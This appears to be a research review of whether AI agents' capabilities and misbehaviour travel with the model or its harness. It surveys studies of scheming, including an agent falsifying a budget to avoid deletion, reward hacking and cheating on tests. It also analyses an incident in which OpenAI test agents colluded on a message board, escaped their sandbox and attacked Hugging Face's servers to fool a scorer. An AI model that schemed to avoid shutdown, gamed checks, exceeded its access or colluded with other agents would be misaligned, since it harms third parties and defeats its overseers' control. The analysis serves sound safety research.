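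The same table shows that much of the training carried over across harnesses. Compared with the model it came from, SWE-Lego gained 24 points in OpenHands, 21 in Claude Code and 30 in mini-swe-agent. Nebius gained 25 points in OpenHands and 19 in Claude Code, but only 8 and 6 in the other two. Training gave both models some general skill at fixing software, along with habits that could hide it. In OpenCode, where SWE-Lego scored 8.4%, its capability was masked in the philosophers' sense, because a program that translated its tool calls might well restore much of its score.

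How much of a model's capability carries over to a new harness seems to depend on the training method. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained on example runs from one harness produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time in another. A model trained with the paper's own method, also in a single harness, did so 83.9% of the time. *CoTrace* (2026) trained models together with a harness and found that on one benchmark most of the gain disappeared in a different harness, though the tasks had also changed. On another benchmark, a model trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead in both harnesses.

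Developers can also fit the harness to the model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that automatically builds a harness for a particular model to use when repairing security flaws. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma-4-31B raised it by 32.2.

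Gundlach and colleagues speculate that companies could train their models in their own harnesses while adjusting those harnesses to suit the models, as Anthropic could with Claude and Claude Code. That would give them an advantage that independent harness developers could not easily copy. The late-2026 results don't show a large advantage of this kind. In Koc and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0% in Claude Code and 65.3% in Hermes, an independent harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 65.3% in Pi, another independent harness. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Code's lead with Opus 5.5 was about two points and not statistically significant.

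A company's models may still fit badly with a rival's harness. All five OpenAI models in Koc and colleagues' test had their lowest scores in Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about ten points lower there than in Codex. One possible reason is that the models were trained with a different harness. Another is the software that connects Claude Code to other companies' models. If training is the reason, the harness used in training helps explain the score even when the model runs in another one.

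### Which capability claims survive

Large differences between models usually remain when the harness changes. In Koc and colleagues' results, each of the four highest-scoring models beat each of the thirteen lowest-scoring ones in every harness they shared. We can reasonably attribute such differences to the models, at least for tasks of that kind. But the top model varied by harness. GPT-6 Astra led in two of the five, Claude Fable 5.2 in two and GPT-6.1 Sol in one. When the leaders are a few points apart, calling one "the best model" is therefore a claim about that model paired with a particular harness.

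Exact scores and costs also depend on the pairing of model and harness. Claims that one harness is better than another often fail when the model changes. Even a fixed model in a fixed harness has no single score, because developers can choose how much the model reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 48.9% at its highest, a bigger change than most harness swaps produce.

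Success is stronger evidence than failure about what a model can do. If Opus 4.5 reproduces a paper in Claude Code, it can do that task with the right support, even if it fails in CORE-Agent. But a model that fails in one harness may succeed in another, so failure is evidence that it can't do the task only after a serious search for a better harness. Someone who tested only with CORE-Agent would have judged Opus 4.5 slightly less capable than its predecessor.

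Success can also mislead if the support supplies the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix for the problem they were meant to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. The agents had produced working fixes, but this was poor evidence that the models could have written them.

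## Whether misbehaviour travels with the model: experiments that vary prompts, tools and settings

How often an agent takes a shortcut, such as downloading the published answer, depends on its propensities rather than its capabilities. If propensities depend mainly on the model's weights, a firm could test a model once and expect similar conduct from every product built on it, but if they depend mainly on the rest of the agent system, the firm would have to test again after each change to the instructions or tools. To find out, researchers have mostly varied one part of the set-up, such as a paragraph of instructions or a single tool, or given many models the same test. They have rarely swapped whole harnesses.

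### From answers to actions

Many safety tests involve no agent; they describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes one that casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing them to something potentially lethal. The paper also lists *EigenBench*, which scored models' values under different personas, among such tests.

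Anyone who uses the answers to predict an agent's conduct relies on an assumption that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization. It holds that a model's responses to described situations carry over to its behaviour in real ones when it runs inside a harness. They give four differences that the behaviour would have to survive:

- Inputs. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines, while an agent has to pick them out of emails, chats and files.
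- Outputs. A questionnaire usually offers a few options. An agent builds its own course of action out of small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- Interaction. A questionnaire ends after one reply, but an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
- Internal processing. A harness prompts the model to plan and supplies it with memories, so the network works through text that a questionnaire never gives it.

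They illustrate the first difference with a model that is due for replacement. In the questionnaire version, the model is told about the replacement and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In the agent version, the news appears in a cheerful email about an upgrade, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody asks the model anything.

In the notation used earlier, a questionnaire samples π_θ(· | c) for short, tidy contexts, while an agent's conduct depends on π_θ(· | c_H(s)) for the long contexts its harness builds, with the same weights in both cases. So if scaffold-generalization fails, the questionnaire may have sampled the wrong contexts, and the harness need not be the source of the misbehaviour.

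Much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect concerns capability. In one study they cite, a simple harness raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. But an agent that becomes more capable might still have the same tendencies. They also cite work showing that models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. This makes questionnaires less reliable, and it's also a problem for tests of agents, which use prompts too.

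Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence comes from studies that compare the same models in chat and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out inside a harness, without any trick to get past their training. Kumar and colleagues found something similar for agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model a standard form of safety training, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the case preliminary and say it is unclear how much models' behaviour usually differs between chat and agentic use.

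Questionnaires also rely on models to report their own conduct accurately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about cheating they had just attempted in its tests. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said prohibited actions were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. If a model misdescribes what it has just done, its answers about what it would do in an imagined case are also doubtful.

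### Changing one thing at a time

The alternative is to put an agent in a situation where it could misbehave and then vary the situation. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues did this in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, which studies scheming, where an agent covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. They built four scenarios in which an agent could complete its task honestly but had some incentive not to. In one, the agent analyses a budget for a user, and the cheapest option is to delete the agent. The agent can report this or falsify the figures.

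The researchers varied three features of the agent (the model, the system prompt and the tools) and three features of its circumstances: how much was at stake for the agent, whether its analysis would decide the outcome, and whether the user said they would check the spreadsheet later. The researchers ran most configurations 100 times.

With ordinary prompts, the models almost never schemed in any scenario, even with the strongest incentives. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified the budget in 3% of runs. The researchers then added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged the agent to be independent and pursue goals. Passages from earlier safety tests, written to provoke misbehaviour, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the budget scenario to 91%. Passages from commercial products mostly made little difference, but one from the Comet browser raised the rate to 59%. That passage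 appeared in the model's reasoning as a justification for deceiving the user.

Hopman and colleagues used this combination of Gemini 3 Pro and the Comet passage to study what else mattered.

| Change to the set-up | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Comet passage removed | 3% |
| File-editing tool removed | 7% |
| All tools removed | 63% |
| Threat of deletion removed | 3% |
| Agent's analysis no longer decisive | 7% |
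| All incentives set to low | 1% |

Their paper's abstract gives 3% rather than 7% for removing a single tool. With 100 runs per configuration, either figure is far below 59%.

Removing the Comet passage, the file-editing tool, the threat or the decisive role lowered the rate by 52 to 56 points, so each was a difference-maker. The four reductions add up to more than 200 points, so they cannot be shares of a common total. The same was true of the invented firm's models and harnesses.

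Hopman and colleagues report that other models responded differently, with Gemini 3 Pro scheming more when it had tools and Gemini Flash and Grok 4 scheming less. Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes raised the rate of scheming, by up to 25 points. The transcripts suggest that this sentence drew the model's attention to the spreadsheet. Hopman and colleagues conclude that associations in the prompt drive such behaviour more than coherent strategy does.

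The drops are large partly because the researchers started with a combination chosen because it had produced a great deal of scheming. Such a combination is likely to contain several elements that are all needed for the scheming to occur. In a typical configuration, the rate was near zero, so removing a tool could hardly have lowered it.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

*Propensity Inference*, AISI's April 2026 study, addresses this problem. Its researchers also saw almost no misbehaviour at first and had to rewrite the test environments until some appeared. They warn against "circular analysis", in which researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and attribute the drop in misbehaviour to its removal. Many other changes would probably have lowered the rate too. To reduce this risk, they tested their revisions on randomly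 chosen models and combinations of factors.

*Propensity Inference* covers 23 models, 11 environments and 628,653 runs. In one environment, the agent compiles a security review and might fail to flag a wrong decision by an automated system. In another, it ranks messages for a chief executive and might suppress one that recommends discontinuing the agent. *Propensity Inference* calls such acts "unsanctioned" rather than misaligned, because confusion could also explain some of them.

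Each run drew its own values for 12 factors. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own, such as a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, a threat to replace it, or human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

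P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

Here b is a baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current value. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each factor multiplies the odds by e^c, whatever the values of the other factors.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* estimates that stating a goal and introducing a conflict over goals each multiply the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 2% to about 3%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. In Hopman and colleagues' study, the Comet passage multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's odds of scheming by about 47. Both results can be right because AISI averaged over many models and environments, while Hopman and colleagues singled out an extreme case.

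When a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a given model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Human review had clear effects less often, and their direction was less consistent. Whether the act would achieve anything also mattered little, which is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences. But the researchers had made this factor subtler than the conflicts and threats, which ran to several paragraphs.

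The results on goals also depend heavily on one environment. In it, a manager asks the agent to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models often asked the manager for clarification instead of sending it, which might be good judgement. When the researchers left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable models.

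AISI also estimates that strategic factors account for about half of the explained behaviour, and 30% to 70% of it in most models. It calculated this split by averaging over the order in which it added the two groups of factors to the regression. The invented firm could do the same with its model and harness. AISI says that other factors might have produced a different split.

The more serious limitation, for the question of whether misbehaviour travels with the model, is that when the regression pools several models, it assumes each factor has the same effect on all of them. Yet adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less. The researchers ran one exploratory test for interactions between factors, found nothing significant and did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects. Hopman and colleagues'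 results on tools are a reason to doubt that expectation, at least for interactions between a model and its tools.

### Goals that come from the prompt

A stated goal was one influence among several in AISI's study, but it is by far the largest in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Ruan, Nair and colleagues built 400 scenarios and varied four factors: a long-term goal, pressure to achieve it, hints about how to do so, and oversight. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025: two sizes of Qwen3, OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model simulated the results of every tool call, in the same way for all five.

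With every factor off, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rates to between 74% and 81%.

Ruan and colleagues' baseline of 22% to 32% is much higher than Hopman and colleagues' near-zero rates, but the two studies counted different things. Hopman and colleagues counted covert misaligned actions, while Ruan and colleagues could also count a run as scheming based on the model's reasoning alone. Ruan and colleagues had also discarded every scenario in which none of their trial models schemed.

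Their automated judge may also have inflated the rates. Compared with human labels, it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall, which is possible only if it labelled every run in the comparison as scheming. The human annotators disagreed with it on roughly one run in six, and the comparison includes no run that the judge correctly labelled as not scheming. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how far to trust the baseline.

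The increase after adding a goal is probably real, though the choice of scenarios may have enlarged it. The researchers chose the scenarios using prompts that included a goal and a hint, so the scenarios may suit those conditions. But Qwen3-8B and o1, which were not used in the selection, showed about the same increase as the other models.

It's less clear what the jump shows about the models. In one example, the prompt gives an agent auditing a bank's security the long-term goal of ensuring its own continued deployment. If the agent then works towards that goal, the goal came from whoever wrote the prompt. The model's contribution was to pursue it covertly instead of refusing or raising the conflict with the user. These runs therefore test how a model handles a bad instruction, and are weak evidence that it would form such a goal unprompted.

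The models responded differently to the same prompts. With detailed hints, o1 schemed in 98% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 69%. Claude schemed less often with a light hint (63%) than with a goal and no hint (76%). Telling the agents that they were being monitored raised the rates of o1, o4-mini and Claude by about five percentage points each. It hardly changed the Qwen models' rates, which were already close to 100%.

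### Instructions and examples

If part of a prompt can produce misbehaviour, another part might prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the exercise legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviours and said that cheating would mean failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the first prompt to 8.5% under the third.

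Changing the instructions removed about three quarters of the cheating, so in that sense they accounted for most of it. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt. Kouremetis reports that a warning increased cheating in four models. Those increases could be chance, because the study's 1,518 runs work out at one per model, exercise and prompt, or only 23 runs for each model under each prompt. It is more certain that some models disregard a clear prohibition.

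The text that prompts an agent to misbehave can also come from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

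Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The weights were the same in both groups, so the difference came from the agents' histories. In this case the misbehaviour travelled with the instance. A fresh instance of the same model would not have this added tendency to cheat, although its 32% baseline would still be a concern.

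### Different models under the same test

All of this shows that the same weights can behave very differently. Evidence that weights matter comes from running the same test on different models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

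OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker's overview does not state whether every model ran in the same harness. If each company's models ran in that company's own harness, part of the gap could come from the harness. This is less of a concern when comparing models from the same company, and those differences are also large. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. It's hard to see how a harness alone would produce that pattern, but running every model in the same harness would give better evidence. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this for programming tasks, running many models in one basic harness.

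The gaps between models were smaller in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates across 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI nevertheless concluded that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how developers train a model, not just by its capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

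Misbehaviour rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend so much on the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

The raw counts in *Propensity Inference* offer the most informative comparison. The researchers built all 11 environments in the same evaluation software and drew the 12 factors the same way for every model. The table shows how often five of the models behaved in an unsanctioned way in three environments: a company email assistant, the email about computer chips, and the security review with an error to flag.

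| Model | Email assistant | Chip purchase | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The models differ greatly in the same situations, but no ranking holds in all three columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks far worse than GPT-5 mini as an email assistant and far better as a security reviewer. The models' norms of reaction cross, like the survival rates of Lewontin's fruit flies, so a firm that tested only one of these jobs could easily choose the wrong model for another.

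Failing to flag an error may reflect carelessness rather than intent. Claude Opus 4.5's rates may be low partly because it suspected a test. In 69% of a sample of its email runs, it at least considered that it might be in one.

The study included both the preview and the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which presumably have very similar weights. Their rates of misbehaviour ranged from about 8% to 92% depending on the environment, but the two versions never differed by more than about five percentage points in the same environment. The pattern of misbehaviour across environments therefore seems to travel with the model, although the average rate depends on which environments the researchers included.

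### Whose tendency the missing tool removed

Gemini 3 Pro's scheming with the Comet passage almost disappeared when the file-editing tool was removed. Removing the tool would have merely masked the model's tendency to scheme, as a block on deletion would, if the model still chose to deceive the user but lacked the means.

The run without any tools counts against that reading. The model schemed 63% of the time in that run, so it could evidently deceive the user without editing a file. If it had been determined to survive, it should have found another way in the 7% condition too. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent with no tools must receive its information differently. But removing the tool most likely changed what the model chose by changing the context.

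So "Gemini 3 Pro schemes" is a poor description, because the model hardly ever schemed across a broad set of contexts, including the ordinary prompts that Hopman and colleagues tried. The results also don't support saying that it wanted to survive, since such a desire should not depend on whether a file editor is available.

It is more accurate to say that Gemini 3 Pro falsifies the budget in more than half of runs when it is given the Comet passage, these tools, a threat of deletion and a decisive role. That tendency is a property of the weights, because any copy of them would do the same in the same context, whoever built the harness, but the conditions it depends on belong to the agent system. The Comet passage alone did not cause the falsification, since the same words could have led a differently trained model to do an honest job with more determination.

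A firm whose agent lacks the file editor may see a rate of 7% in its own tests, or zero with a different prompt. If it then adds an editing tool in a routine update, the rate could rise to 59%, even though the weights and instructions have not changed. Hopman and colleagues therefore warn that a low rate in one configuration gives limited assurance about nearby ones.

Further experiments could establish how narrow the conditions are. The scheming would look more like a general trait of the model if it returned with other editing tools, with paraphrases of the passage and in other harnesses, and more like a quirk of one combination if it needed that exact passage and tool. Hopman and colleagues, AISI, and Ruan and colleagues all changed parts of a set-up rather than swapping one complete harness for another. OpenAI did compare complete harnesses after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

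## A case examined: OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI made that comparison while investigating how agents in one of its own tests had broken into another company's servers. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long reports on 26 August 2026, with enough figures to check the competing attributions. But the incident was not a planned experiment, so some of the comparisons needed to settle an attribution are missing.

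### What happened in July 2026

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without internet access in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cybersecurity work, in order to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was one run of a model on one task, and OpenAI meant it to work alone.

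All the agents could install software from the same package store, Artifactory. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there. Other agents replied, and within hours more than 50 were using Artifactory as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

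Agents also reached the internet through Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them to the board. The next day agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

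When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems, and a day later they linked those agents to the Hugging Face attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag, or answer, for any task, and calls the attack "an offshoot" of their joint effort to cheat. Having read the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to fail them unless they had obtained the flag by the intended route. But OpenAI's scorer didn't check the route, so the agents could have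 passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### Six days on site

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the third, they had about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of these transcripts while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer, and the investigators cannot rule out subtler changes.

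They could not query the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could read what it had done, but they could not test how it behaved with a tool or a sentence of its instructions removed, as Hopman and colleagues had done with Gemini 3 Pro.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled them. Sol's two roles also show how much the set-up matters. With its cybersecurity filters off, the same model took part in the attack in one set-up and helped investigate it in another.

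OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The most detailed account of those subjects comes from OpenAI itself.

### The research model's share of the attackers

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. About 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available. It is tempting to conclude that the research model was far more inclined to attack, but a share is not a rate. If OpenAI launched N_R agents with the research model and N_S with Sol, the ratio of their rates of joining is

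rate_R / rate_S = (0.95 / 0.05) × (N_S / N_R) = 19 × N_S / N_R

If equal numbers of agents ran the two models, an agent running the research model was 19 times as likely to join as one running Sol. If 95% of the agents ran the research model, the two were equally likely to join, and if 99% did, an agent running Sol was about five times as likely. OpenAI has not published how many agents ran each model. Wijk and colleagues give only a total of "tens of thousands" across several models, and note that OpenAI removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

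Comparing only the agents that used the board avoids this problem. A search for such agents found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If the 95% and 5% apply to the roughly 700 attackers, about 665 ran the research model and 35 ran Sol. About 62% of the research model's agents on the board would then have joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. This is weak evidence that the research model was more willing to join, because the figures are rounded and Sol's agents may have had smaller budgets or finished before the attack began.

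OpenAI's training records are better evidence that the weights mattered. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, agents probed systems outside their task more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. The research model and Sol are similar in scale, so if the research model was more inclined to attack, its training is a more likely reason than its scale.

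The agents' behavior after OpenAI erased their messages also points to the weights. Agents had first used Artifactory as a message board during training in May. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which wiped the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day. Within about a day, agents had set up two new boards by a different method. The agent that started the main one was unaware of the other, which had appeared about five hours earlier. These agents could not have copied the idea from the erased messages. The most likely explanation is that training had made the model inclined to look for other agents, though the behavior also required a store where agents could leave traces for each other.

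Other models behaved similarly. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. "The research model did it" may therefore be too specific, just as "scarlet" was in the pigeon example.

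### The 198 unsolved tasks

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks in all, so they discussed no more than 15 of the other 700.

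The transcripts suggest why. Agents typically tried the intended method, concluded that it could not work and then looked for another way to pass. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but cited both the impossible task and its peers' behavior as reasons to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An unsolved task may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, at least 70 of the 700 "solved" tasks had no legitimate solution, yet OpenAI's models produced correct flags for them. The models could have done so by cheating, since OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

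Part of the 47-fold difference may come from how long the agents worked rather than how hard their tasks were. An agent stops when it solves its task but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the more they reasoned, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing agents on solved and unsolved tasks after the same amount of work.

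The unsolved tasks also cannot explain why most of the agents assigned to them never reached the board. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents. If OpenAI spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 were assigned an unsolved one. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, they made up at most 27% of it.

### A hundredfold drop in another harness

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, a production harness and system prompt cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was under the plainer prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. If the result holds up, the same model would often break into other systems in one set-up and hardly ever in another.

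It is unclear which product OpenAI tested. According to one passage of its technical report, the ChatGPT harness caused a drop of "over 100x". According to a later passage, the Codex harness caused a drop to under 1%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, mentions only ChatGPT. The two figures are equivalent, so OpenAI may have run one experiment and named the wrong product in one passage, or it may have run two experiments.

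OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested. That model was probably not the one that led the attack, because OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, which left only a few days to design and run the experiment. OpenAI writes that the propensity "can drop" this far, which may describe its best result rather than the average.

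The experiment changed the software and the instructions together. Codex's system prompt encourages the agent to stay within bounds, and instructions alone can have very large effects, as the Comet passage did on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI could separate their effects by also testing the production harness with the plain prompt and the plain harness with the production prompt. Until then, the result is evidence about the agent system as a whole, not about the harness in the narrow sense.

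Making each agent a hundred times less likely to join an attack might still leave a substantial risk in a test of this size. Suppose 20,000 agents each had a 3.5% chance of joining, which would give 700 attackers. Cutting the chance to 0.035% would leave seven on average. If the agents acted independently, the chance of having no attackers would be e⁻⁷, or about 0.1%. The improvement might be greater in practice, because many of the 700 joined only after others had shown them how. But a few agents can be enough to start an attack, since a single agent both found the Hugging Face credentials and discovered the first way to extract data from its servers.

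OpenAI's products have other safeguards that were missing from the test. In "auto-review", a second model checks risky actions before the harness runs them. OpenAI also uses monitors that read agents' reasoning and alert its staff. Both safeguards act on what the model has already written, so they mask a tendency rather than remove it. OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the incident, and auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour.

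### What the message board added

Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They had no solitary agents for comparison, and they concede that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge without further experiments. But no experiment is needed to show that some of the results required more than one agent. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot use what its own submission reveals about how the scorer works. Several agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks so that others could learn how it works.

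Some of the board's advantage came from numbers alone. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working password, one agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The agents need no common plan for this, only a place to post the password.

The timing of the attack is the best evidence that the messages changed what agents did. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort against Hugging Face. After one of them demonstrated a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, participation rose to over 90%. That figure covers 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. They were reading new messages, but their weights and tasks had not changed since the previous evening.

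The board does not explain the whole difference between this 90% and the 3.5% or less of all launched agents that joined the attack. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way around their tasks, so they were more likely than other agents to cheat even without it.

A message from another agent could also lead an agent to set aside its objections. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

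By List and Pettit's standard, the group itself attacked Hugging Face only if it could make decisions as a group, and the evidence that it could is mixed. The agents had conventions for assigning work and for pausing or vetoing actions. One agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another vetoed it. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. Other agents complained that their requests to pause had no effect.

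Salvaggio's description of the agents as one model run 1,200 times is nearly right, though at least two models were involved. The agents' similarity may have made cooperation easier. They often understood very terse messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack:

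- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
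- On 4 July, heavy use by agents made Artifactory crash. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI rebuilt it and paused some tests.
- On 7 July, cybersecurity tests resumed.

OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. But responders had identified the board about a week earlier, so the failure was in communication.

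OpenAI had also given its agents shared credentials for Artifactory, which they used to build the first board without exploiting any flaw. The credentials explain that board better than the one behind the attack, because OpenAI withdrew them from new tests on 5 and 6 July and agents built another board without them. The decision to resume testing before anyone had understood the agents' communication contributed more directly to the attack, because it led to the launch of the agents that carried it out.

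The wording of the task may also have contributed. The instructions limited agents to the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI's scorer did not enforce this, so the warning was false and may have encouraged agents to look for ways to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

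### Different subjects and different questions

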